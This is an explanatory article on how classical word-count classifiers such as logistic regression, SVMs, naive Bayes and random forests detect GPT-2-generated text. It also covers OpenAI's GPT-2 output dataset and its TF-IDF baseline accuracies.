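# Classical classifiers for detecting GPT-2-generated text: which algorithms work and how accurate they are

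## The detection task, GPT-2 and the available data

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Researchers did much of the early detection work on GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019.

A classical classifier turns a text into a list of fixed features, usually word counts, and applies a learned rule such as logistic regression to that list. This older approach needs little computation and no pretrained neural network. A neural detector starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which its developers train further on labelled examples of human and machine text. How well either kind works depends heavily on which GPT-2 text it has to detect, so its scores can't be interpreted without knowing the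 data.

### Two labels

The task is usually binary classification, in which a detector labels a text "human" or "machine". *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way, and *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020), a survey of the early literature, describes classification as the common approach. Most detectors compute a score for each text and label it "machine" if the score passes a threshold.

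Labelling every text as either human or machine is a simplification. A model's draft that a person then rewrote fits neither label, and *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that most studies still consider only the binary case. This problem hardly arises in experiments on GPT-2, because the experimenters generated the machine texts themselves and know where every text came from. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) argues that human writing is so varied that a classifier which treats it as one distribution will miss much of it. That problem does affect GPT-2 experiments, so the choice of human texts matters a great deal.

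### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 is a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. OpenAI trained it on WebText, which *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes as slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. To get pages of decent quality without reading them, OpenAI collected pages whose links on the discussion site Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. It left out Wikipedia and any link from after December 2017.

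OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2 with different numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and released them one at a time over nine months.

| Size | Older name for the same model | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M | August 2019 |
| 1.5B | 1542M | November 2019 |

"GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" are the same model, which can confuse anyone comparing papers. OpenAI's *gpt-2* (2019), the model's code repository, includes a note that the original parameter counts were wrong, but the old figures remain in the first paper and in the file names of the public data.

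OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the staged release was meant to leave time to study each model before the next one came out, and detection was part of that study. Human readers were a weak safeguard. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples. When the largest model came out in November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 is now far behind the models of 2026, and detection results on it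 from 2019 to 2022 apply to GPT-2, not to its successors.

### How GPT-2 produces a text

GPT-2 works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. At each step the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one, appends it, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

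P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The procedure for picking the next token is separate from the network, and the same network produces text with quite different statistics under different procedures. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and each candidate word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Pure sampling | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 |
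|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| bowl | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| cup | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| jug | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| sink | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| all other tokens together | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Pure sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution. Four times in a hundred, the draw lands among the thousands of words in the last row, most of which fit badly. If this tail held 4% of the probability at every step, fewer than 2 in 100 passages of 100 tokens would avoid it altogether (0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017). Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, attribute the incoherence of purely sampled text to this "unreliable tail".

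Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and divides each one's probability by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Here the three kept tokens have a total probability of 0.80, so "glass" rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of top tokens (the nucleus) whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens varies. In the example, the probabilities of "glass", "bowl" and "cup" add up to only 0.80, so "jug" is included too, and each probability is divided by 0.90 to rescale it. After "Once upon a", where "time" might have a probability of 0.97, the nucleus would be that single word, while top-k with k = 3 would still include two poor candidates.

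Actual experiments use larger values. OpenAI set k to 40, and Ippolito and colleagues used k = 40 and p = 0.96. OpenAI's documents often label pure samples "Temperature = 1". Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Truncated sampling changes word frequencies in ways that a detector can measure by counting words. Ippolito and colleagues found that, in text from the 774M model, the 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of top-k output. In human text, and in text from pure and nucleus sampling, it took at least 1,100 different tokens to cover the same share. Clark, Radford and Wu, in OpenAI's notes on its first detectors, observed that truncated samples contain too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. People tend to miss these imbalances but notice unlikely words, so the sampling method that best fools human readers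 tends to be the easiest for a program to detect.

### The GPT-2 output dataset

In May 2019, OpenAI published a collection of GPT-2 text for detection research alongside the 355M model. According to OpenAI's description of the files, the human class consists of 250,000 documents from the WebText test set, which OpenAI held back when it trained GPT-2. For each of the four GPT-2 sizes, the machine class contains 250,000 texts generated with pure sampling and 250,000 generated with top-k sampling (k = 40).

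Pairing each of the eight machine collections with the same human documents gives eight separate detection problems. Every collection has a training file of 250,000 texts and validation and test files of 5,000 texts each. The WebText test set is called a test set because GPT-2 never trained on it, but a detector may train on most of it. A full test on one problem uses 10,000 texts, half human and half machine, so guessing scores 50%. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI's own logistic regression scored between 74% and 97% across the eight problems. Because OpenAI used the same algorithm each time, the choice of algorithm does not explain the spread.

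Jawahar and colleagues also list nucleus samples in the same quantities, and product reviews from a GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The reviews are short (the human-written ones have a median length of 115 words), so a detector has fewer words to count.

Using WebText for the human texts makes the test harder and fairer. Held-out WebText has the same mix of topics and styles as the text GPT-2 was trained on, so a classifier has to rely mostly on differences between GPT-2's writing and human writing. If the human texts were Victorian novels, a classifier could score very well by recognising Victorian novels, without learning anything about GPT-2.

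The choice of human texts may strongly affect a detector's measured accuracy. Ippolito and colleagues compare their results with those of *GLTR* (2019), a tool that ranks each word of a text by how probable GPT-2 or BERT makes it. The GLTR team trained a logistic regression on four counts of these ranks and reached an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. Its human texts were children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles. Ippolito and colleagues used the same kind of features but took web text as the human class, and their AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. They call the choice of human text the likely cause. The comparison is not controlled, but the drop is large enough to justify checking which human texts were used for any reported accuracy.

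Good results on the dataset's web pages are little evidence that a detector will work on student essays or tweets, and Ippolito and colleagues advise choosing human texts from the genres that a forger would imitate. They also point out that when text is generated without a prompt, the first token of a top-k sample is always one of the same k tokens, which makes detection easier. In one version of their own data, they removed this artefact by starting each machine text with the first token of a human one.

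### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector labels 100 machine texts and 100 human texts, with "machine" as the positive class.

| | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 |
| Human-written | 10 | 90 |

The usual measures follow from these four numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all texts with the right label: (80 + 90) / 200 = 85%.
- Precision is the share of texts labelled "machine" that a machine did write: 80 / 90 = 89%.
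- Recall is the share of machine texts that the detector catches: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 84%.
- The false positive rate is the share of human texts labelled "machine": 10 / 100 = 10%.

AUC is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so calculating it requires the detector's scores, not just its labels. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUC but poor accuracy if its threshold is badly chosen.

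Some papers reverse the classes. Jawahar and colleagues, for instance, use "false positive" for a machine-written review that their detector took for human.

Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how well a detector works where machine text is rare. If the detector above checks 10,000 texts, 100 of them machine-generated, it catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 990 human texts, so its precision falls from 89% on the balanced test to about 7%. This is why OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Its research at the time put existing methods in the low to mid 90s.

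All these measures assume that the detector has not seen the test texts. A classifier learns its rule from a training set of labelled texts. Developers compare settings on a validation set and keep a test set aside for the final score. Cross-validation splits one collection into k parts and tests on each part after training on the others. A blind test set is stricter because developers cannot see its labels while they build and choose their system. Careless splitting can inflate the score in any of these setups.

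### Three families of detector

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the detectors of 2019 into three families, in order of complexity. Simple classifiers, including those based on word counts, learn from scratch to separate a model's output from human text. They have few parameters and are easy to deploy. Zero-shot detectors use a generative model such as GPT-2 without further training and classify a text by the probabilities the model assigns to it. The simplest version adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens and compares the total with a threshold. Fine-tuned detectors are pretrained language models trained further on labelled human and machine texts. The neural detectors in the later comparisons are of this type.

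The line between classical and other classifiers is a little blurry. Here it depends on the features, whatever algorithm is applied to them. Logistic regression on GLTR's rank counts is simple, but the counts come from a pretrained network, so it does not count as a classical classifier.

Newer surveys classify detection methods differently. *MD-ProTector* (2026) distinguishes watermarking, zero-shot statistical methods and supervised classifiers. Watermarking adds a recognisable pattern to text during generation, so it cannot help detect existing GPT-2 samples that were generated without one. The supervised group includes every method that learns from labelled examples, so classifiers that only count words no longer have their own category. *MD-ProTector* describes the typical supervised classifier as a detector built on BERT or RoBERTa.

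## How the classical classifiers work on word counts

All the classical classifiers take a row of adjusted word counts as input, and experimenters prepare it in much the same way for each algorithm. The algorithms differ in how they learn a rule from labelled texts and in how well they handle tens of thousands of columns that are nearly all zero.

### From a text to a row of counts

The first step, tokenising, splits a text into tokens, which here are usually whole words, whereas GPT-2's own tokens can be fragments of words. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the manual of a free Python library for machine learning, describes a default tokeniser that keeps only words of at least two letters. It drops "I", "a" and all punctuation, and splits "we've" into "we" and "ve". This hardly matters for sorting news stories by topic, but it could matter for detecting GPT-2, because Clark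 and colleagues found too many pronouns in truncated samples, and "I" is one of the most common pronouns.

The program then counts each word. The manual's example uses four tiny documents: (1) "This is the first document.", (2) "This is the second second document.", (3) "And the third one." and (4) "Is this the first document?"

| Document | and | document | first | is | one | second | the | third | this |
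|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Documents 1 and 4 get identical rows, although one is a statement and the other a question, because a bag of words records how often each word occurs but not where. Adding bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, restores a little of the word order. The four documents contain 12 different bigrams, so the table grows from 9 columns to 21, and the new column for "is this" distinguishes the question from the statement.

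Real tables are far wider. According to scikit-learn's documentation, 10,000 short texts such as emails might contain 100,000 different words, while each text uses only 100 to 1,000. At least 99% of the cells are then zero, so software saves memory by storing only the nonzero ones. Bigrams add many more columns, most of them for pairs that occur once or twice. Developers therefore limit the vocabulary. In *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfVectorizer*, min_df drops terms found in too few documents, max_df drops terms found in too many, and max_features keeps only a chosen number of the most frequent terms. The vocabulary comes from the training texts, so a word that first appears in a test text has no column and the program ignores it.

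Some developers also delete stop words, very common words such as "and", "the" and "him". This doesn't improve most text classification, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (2026). It looks like a mistake for detection, because deleting stop words removes clues such as a surplus of pronouns.

### TF-IDF and length normalisation

In raw counts, "the" and "is" have much larger numbers than words that occur once or twice. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying each count (the term frequency) by an inverse document frequency, which is higher for words found in fewer documents. With n documents in total, df of which contain the term, the library's default formula is:

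idf = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)) + 1

In the four documents above, "and" occurs in one, so its idf is ln(5/2) + 1 = 1.92. "The" occurs in all four, so its idf is ln(5/5) + 1 = 1. The 1s inside the fraction act like an extra document that contains every term, which prevents division by zero. The 1 added at the end keeps the idf of words that occur in every document from being zero. A textbook version of the formula, ln(n / (1 + df)), would give "the" a negative weight, ln(4/5) = −0.22.

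Document 2 contains "second" twice, which gives it a value of 2 × 1.92 = 3.83. "The" has a value of 1, and "document", "is" and "this" have 1.22 each. The last adjustment, length normalisation, divides the row by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. This row's length is 4.49, so "second" becomes 0.85, "the" becomes 0.22 and the other three become 0.27. Repeating the document's text would double the counts but leave the normalised row unchanged, so long and short texts reach the classifier on the same scale.

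In a large collection, idf values vary widely. In a training set of 500,000 texts, the size of one of OpenAI's detection problems, a word found in five texts has an idf of about 12.3, against 1 for a word found in all of them. TF-IDF originated in search engines, where a rare word is a good guide to what a page is about. It's less obvious that detection should favour rare words, because GPT-2's writing may differ from human writing in its use of very common ones. TF-IDF values are also noisy for very short texts, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, recording only whether each word occurs can be more stable.

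### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives every column a weight, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values in the row, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. A positive weight counts towards "machine" and a negative one towards "human". The total z is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a machine wrote the text, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability:

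p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The classifier labels the text "machine" if p is above 0.5, or equivalently if z is above 0. The example below uses the sentence "She said she loved London", with invented idf values and weights, a bias of 0, and a row whose Euclidean length is 9 before normalisation.

| Word | Count | idf | Count × idf | Normalised | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 2.70 | 1.2 |
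| said | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| loved | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| london | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 | −1.50 | −1.0 |

The pronoun slightly outweighs the place name. The contributions add up to z = 0.5, so p = 0.62 and the label is "machine".

Training looks for weights that give the correct labels high probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, measure the error on one text with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p if the text is machine-written and −ln(1 − p) if it is human. The loss for the sentence above would be 0.47 if a machine wrote it and 0.97 if a person did. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. For one text, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of word j is (p − y)xⱼ, where y is 1 for machine and 0 for human. If the text doesn't contain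 the word, xⱼ is 0 and the text doesn't change that weight. The loss is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest one.

Minimising the loss alone would go badly with so many columns. Suppose a surname occurs in just one training text, and GPT-2 wrote that text. A higher weight for the surname always lowers the loss on that text and costs nothing on the others, so the weight would grow without limit. The classifier would have memorised a name. This is overfitting, and lecture slides from UMass (2025) give L2 regularisation as the remedy for logistic regression. It adds a penalty on large weights:

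minimise ½(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × (total loss on the training texts)

C is the main setting. A small C keeps the weights close to zero, while a large C lets them fit the training texts more closely. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on validation data. The penalty also makes TF-IDF matter to a linear classifier. Without the penalty, training could cancel out a low idf by choosing a larger weight, so idf would matter only through its effect on length normalisation. With the penalty, common words are held back because they need larger weights than rare words to have the same influence, and larger weights are penalised more.

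This pipeline is still in use. The model card *TF-IDF Logistic Regression AI-Text Detector* (rasbt, 2026) describes a detector that applies logistic regression to word-level TF-IDF features, with a cross-validation accuracy of 98.17% on a newer collection of human and AI text. The training texts came from the same collection, and the card warns that performance may change with other generators and domains. *Building an AI Text Detector From Scratch* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a classifier's score is a probability relative to its training data and shouldn't be read as a general probability that AI wrote the text.

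### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine (SVM) also computes z = w·x + b, shorthand for the weighted sum above, and labels a text by the sign of z. It learns the weights with a different aim. If each text is a point in a space with one dimension per column, the weights define a flat boundary between the classes, and the SVM looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side. Some texts will fall inside the strip or on the wrong side, so the objective in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* trades width against violations. With y = 1 for machine and y = −1 for human, it amounts to:

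minimise ½(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × (sum over the training texts of max(0, 1 − yz))

The first term is small when the margin is wide. The second adds nothing for a text that is on the correct side of the boundary, at or beyond the margin (yz at least 1). A machine text with z = 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and a human text with the same score has a loss of 1.5. C again sets the balance between the two terms, and a lower C allows more margin violations to get a wider margin.

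Apart from the loss, this is the same objective as in logistic regression. Texts far from the boundary have no influence on a trained SVM, while even these texts have a small influence on logistic regression. Given the same columns and a well-chosen C, I would not expect the two to disagree often. A large gap between them in a paper is a reason to check the settings.

A kernel SVM can draw a curved boundary. It compares a new text x with the training texts on or inside the margin, called support vectors, and takes a weighted vote:

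z = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Training sets the weights αᵢ, and K measures how similar two texts are. The most common choice of K is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two rows. For length-normalised TF-IDF rows, the squared distance runs from 0 for identical rows to 2 for texts with no words in common. With γ (gamma) at 1, the similarity runs from 1 down to e⁻² ≈ 0.14. With γ at 10, it falls almost to zero for unrelated texts, and each training text affects only its close neighbours. If γ and C are both large, the classifier can fit the training texts very closely and generalise poorly.

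Gaggar, Bhagchandani and Oza (2023), in *Machine-Generated Text Detection using Deep Learning*, trained an RBF SVM on TF-IDF features to separate human sentences from rewordings by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a later OpenAI model. Its AUC was 0.92 on the training texts and 0.85 on the test texts, which suggests some overfitting. Kernel SVMs are also slow to train on large collections. According to scikit-learn, training time grows between the square and the cube of the number of texts, so training on twice as many texts takes four to eight times as long. The training time of scikit-learn's fast linear SVM grows almost in proportion to the number of texts.

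### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes estimates how likely each class is to produce the words in a text by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words within that class. It then multiplies each result by the share of training texts in that class and picks the class with the larger product. The calculation is simple because it assumes that word order doesn't matter and that, within a class, each word occurs independently of the others.

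Training requires only counting. The multinomial version, the usual one for word counts, estimates how often each word occurs in a class:

P(word | class) = (count of the word in the class + α) / (all words in the class + α × vocabulary size)

The main setting, α, smooths the rates. Without smoothing, any text containing a word that never occurred in the human training texts would get a human probability of zero. Jurafsky and Martin show this with miniature film reviews. Their negative reviews have 14 words in total, none of them "fun", and the whole vocabulary has 20 distinct words. With α = 1, "fun" gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(14 + 20) = 1/34 in the negative class, and the classifier can still label "predictable with no fun" as negative.

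For "She said she loved London", suppose the training texts gave these smoothed rates, again invented.

| Word | Per 10,000 machine words | Per 10,000 human words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| said | 33 | 30 | 1.1 |
| loved | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| london | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

"She" occurs twice, so the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.24 to 1 in favour of a machine, a probability of 0.55, assuming the two classes are equally common. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln 1.24 = 0.21, in which each word contributes its count times ln(machine rate / human rate). Naive Bayes is therefore a linear classifier too, with weights that take one simple calculation per word. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to separate the classes, which takes longer but can correct for words that tend to occur together.

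scikit-learn's *Naive Bayes* calls the method a decent classifier but a bad estimator, whose probabilities are "not to be taken too seriously". The label depends only on which class comes out ahead, and it can be right even when the probability is far too extreme. The same chapter describes a Bernoulli version, which records only presence or absence and also counts the absence of a word as evidence. It may suit shorter documents better.

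### Random forests, and why sparse counts are awkward for trees

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a text through a series of yes-or-no tests on single columns, such as whether the value for "she" is above 0.3, until the text reaches a leaf that holds a label or a probability. The forest averages the trees' probabilities or takes a majority vote of their labels.

The training procedure builds a tree one question at a time, rather than minimising a single formula for the whole tree. At each step, it picks the question that leaves the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of machine texts in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group with only one class. Two sources of randomness make the trees differ. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is as large as the original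 set but drawn with replacement, so it contains only about 63% of the different texts. At each split, the training procedure also considers only a random subset of the columns, whose size is often the square root of the total number. The main settings are the number of trees, their maximum depth and the size of the column subset.

This procedure works poorly on word counts. Suppose half of 1,000 texts are by GPT-2, and a word occurs in eight of the machine texts and two of the human ones. The word is a useful clue, with odds of 4 to 1, but a question about it separates out only ten texts and leaves the other 990 almost evenly mixed, so the average impurity falls only from 0.5 to 0.498. With 100,000 columns, each split chooses from about 316 words, and a text with 300 different words contains, on average, about one of them. A path of 30 questions can use at most 30 columns, whereas a linear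 classifier adds up the small contributions of all 300 words.

Linear models also need just one weight per column, and the penalty keeps the weights of uninformative words small. According to scikit-learn, SVMs remain effective even with more columns than training texts. Trees can learn that one word matters only when another is absent, which a linear model can't do unless a developer adds a column for the combination, but it's doubtful how much of GPT-2's style depends on such combinations. The idf factor itself doesn't affect trees, because multiplying a whole column by a constant doesn't change the order of its values, though length normalisation still affects them.

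In *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) tried logistic regression, a random forest and an SVM on TF-IDF features of human and bot tweets. They note that these features lose word order and are so sparse that they require a very large number of examples. The need for examples should affect the random forest most, because every split divides the available examples again.

### Voting and stacking

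An ensemble combines several classifiers. In hard voting, each classifier votes for a label and the majority wins. In soft voting, the ensemble averages their probabilities. The two methods can give different labels. If three classifiers give a text probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40 of being machine-written, hard voting returns "human" by two votes to one, but soft voting returns "machine" because the average is 0.58.

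Soft voting works properly only if the models' probabilities are comparable. An SVM produces scores rather than probabilities, so the developer has to convert them, usually with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the scores. Naive Bayes tends to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1 on long texts, and one such value can outweigh correct but less extreme probabilities from two other classifiers.

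Stacking trains another classifier on the outputs of the base classifiers, so that it can learn which of them to rely on. These outputs should come from texts that the base classifiers did not train on. Otherwise the most overfitted one will look the most reliable.

Combining classifiers helps when they make different errors. Suppose three classifiers are each right on 80% of texts and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90% of the time. If all three fail on the same texts, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If every misclassified text is misclassified by exactly two of the three, the majority is wrong on 30% of texts. Classifiers that learn from the same word counts will share many of their errors, so the gain is usually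 much smaller than it would be if their errors were independent.

In *An Ensemble Method Based on the Combination of Transformers*, Liyanage and Buscaldi (2023) combined naive Bayes, an SVM and a third linear classifier on the same bag of words, using text from newer generators. Naive Bayes alone had an F1 of 89.0, compared with 90.3 for voting and 88.2 for stacking. Bagging, which trains copies of a model on bootstrap samples as a random forest does, reached 91.6. Boosting, which trains models in sequence and gives more weight to the difficult texts, reached 90.3. These differences are small, and they are hard to interpret because the classifiers were partly separating law from sport. The words that most favoured "human" included "plaintiff" and "defendant", while "league" and "players" favoured "machine". Liyanage and Buscaldi doubt that the results apply to detection in general.

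### Why longer texts are easier

Clark and colleagues found that short documents were harder for OpenAI's logistic regression, and the reason follows from the arithmetic of naive Bayes. Suppose that some class of words, perhaps pronouns, makes up 10% of the tokens in machine text and 8% in human text. (Both figures are invented.) A token from this class multiplies the odds of a machine author by 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, which adds ln 1.25 = 0.223 to the log-odds. Any other token multiplies them by 0.90/0.92, which subtracts 0.022. The average over the tokens of a machine text is:

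0.10 × 0.223 − 0.90 × 0.022 ≈ 0.0025

Evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A single token provides almost no evidence. If the tokens are independent, 100 of them provide 0.25 nats on average, which moves even odds to about 1.3 to 1. A thousand provide 2.5 nats, which moves even odds to about 12 to 1.

A 100-token machine text contains 10 words of this class on average and a human one 8, but either count typically varies by about 3 by chance, so the two ranges overlap heavily. At 1,000 tokens the averages are 100 and 80, and the counts vary by only about 9. The ranges overlap less in longer texts because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to length, while the random variation grows with the square root of length. The best possible rule based on this count alone would be right about 64% of the time at 100 tokens and 87% at 1,000. Real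 classifiers add up many such clues and do better at both lengths.

The independence assumption fails in real text because words cluster. An article about one woman will contain "she" dozens of times whether a person or GPT-2 wrote it, and after the first few, each occurrence adds little evidence. In an extreme case where every token had an exact duplicate, 1,000 tokens would hold only 500 independent observations. The real evidence would be 1.27 nats, or odds of 3.5 to 1, but naive Bayes would still calculate odds of 12 to 1. Adding bigrams makes the double counting worse, since one occurrence of "New York" raises the counts for "new", "york" and "new york". Logistic regression can share the weight among columns that rise and fall together, but it also gives the tenth "she" as much weight as the first.

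With length-normalised TF-IDF, two texts with the same proportions of words have the same feature values, and so the same score, even if one is ten times as long. The classifier's confidence therefore doesn't rise with length as it does in naive Bayes. Longer texts are still easier to classify, because their word proportions are less noisy.

Measured curves are much rougher than the theoretical ones. Gaggar and colleagues' RBF SVM had an AUC of 0.80 on texts of 10 to 14 words, 0.88 at 25 to 29, 0.81 at 80 to 89, 0.95 at 100 to 109 and 0.57 at 120 to 129. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Among the longest texts, the AUC of their best neural detector also fell from 1 to 0.5 between neighbouring length bands, which suggests that those bands contained very few texts.

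### What word counts miss

Bigrams record only which words are next to each other. Shuffling the sentences of a 20-sentence article would leave every single-word count the same and could change only the 19 bigrams that span two sentences. The article might no longer make sense, but the classifier would give it almost the same score. Longer n-grams capture a little more context, but they add many more columns, most of them for n-grams that occur too rarely to learn from.

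For the same reason, word counts don't reveal contradictions. Suppose an article gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but later gives 1950 as the year builders finished it. Its row has a 1 in the column for each year, as would the row of a coherent article that mentions both. Word counts don't reveal topic drift either, because a text that moves from the bridge to cake recipes can have the same counts as one about a bakery beside the bridge.

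Word counts also treat every word as unrelated to every other, so evidence about "car" doesn't affect the weight of "automobile". Word embeddings address this by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. Averaging the embeddings of the words in a text usually works better than a bag of words on shorter texts, according to the UMass slides. But the embeddings typically come from a network already trained on other text, so this method falls outside the classical group.

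These gaps matter most for text generated by pure sampling, which distorts the frequencies of common words much less than top-k sampling does. More of the evidence that this text is machine-generated is in how its sentences fit together, which word counts don't measure.

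## OpenAI's logistic regression baseline on its own GPT-2 dataset

When OpenAI published its GPT-2 output dataset in May 2019, it included a simple detector and invited others to improve on it. The detector applies logistic regression to TF-IDF values for unigrams and bigrams. OpenAI ran it on all eight collections of machine-generated text, so its results can be compared across four model sizes and two sampling methods.

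### Training and settings

For each of the eight problems, the dataset has 500,000 training texts, half from WebText and half from GPT-2. Clark, Radford and Wu only outline the method in their notes. The vocabulary limits and the values of the regularisation setting C are in the accompanying script, baseline.py. OpenAI labelled its last change to the script "update to gridsearch". A grid search trains the classifier once for each setting on a list and keeps the setting that scores best.

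The dataset has separate validation files with 5,000 texts per class, so the search probably used one fixed validation set rather than k-fold cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation would require five training runs on 400,000 texts for every value of C, with little benefit, because 10,000 validation texts are already enough to measure accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point.

In *Feature-based detection of automated language models* (2021), Fröhling and Zubiaga ran their own version of the baseline on the same data with a vocabulary of 100,000 terms. They scored about 3 points below OpenAI on pure samples and about 1 point below on top-k samples. The smaller vocabulary may explain part of the difference, since half a million web pages contain far more than 100,000 different bigrams. Other teams scored even lower with word counts. For example, *Artificial Text Detection via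 Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021) reports 68.1% on text from the 124M model.

GPT-2 generated these samples without being given a topic. According to *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022), the dataset's owners said they had prompted the model with only its end-of-text marker, the token that separates documents. GPT-2 then starts a new document, much like another page from WebText, which keeps the topics of the two classes close together. Using the same prompt every time also limits the first token of every top-k sample to the same 40 choices, but this could help the baseline only indirectly, through the effect of those tokens on the words that follow.

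### The eight scores

Clark and colleagues report these accuracies. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| GPT-2 size | Pure sampling | Top-k, k = 40 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.29% | 96.79% | 8.50 |
| 355M | 88.94% | 95.22% | 6.28 |
| 774M | 77.16% | 94.43% | 17.27 |
| 1.5B | 74.31% | 92.69% | 18.38 |

Larger models are harder to detect overall, but with pure sampling, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as models grow. It is 0.65 points higher for the 355M model than for the 124M model, a difference that could be chance because each score has a standard error of about 0.3. Accuracy then falls by almost 12 points between 355M and 774M and by another 3 points between 774M and 1.5B. The number of parameters doesn't explain this pattern, because four-fifths of the whole decline comes when it roughly doubles from 355M to 774M, even though nearly tripling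 it from 124M to 355M makes no clear difference.

OpenAI did not explain the sudden drop. A study of human readers by Kreps and McCain at Cornell University, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, offers a loose parallel. It found a smaller difference in credibility between news articles from the 774M and 1.5B models than between those from the 355M and 774M models. Perhaps GPT-2's writing improved most between 355M and 774M. But this is weak evidence, because the readers judged articles that continued a real news story, while the baseline classified unprompted web text. The table is also a poor basis for predicting how the baseline would do on a larger model, because it covers only four sizes and shows only one large drop.

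Top-k accuracy falls more evenly from each model size to the next, by 1.57, 0.79 and 1.74 points. This total decline of about 4 points more than doubles the error rate, from 3.21% for the 124M model to 7.31% for the 1.5B model. On a test set of 10,000 texts, that is an increase from 321 errors to 731.

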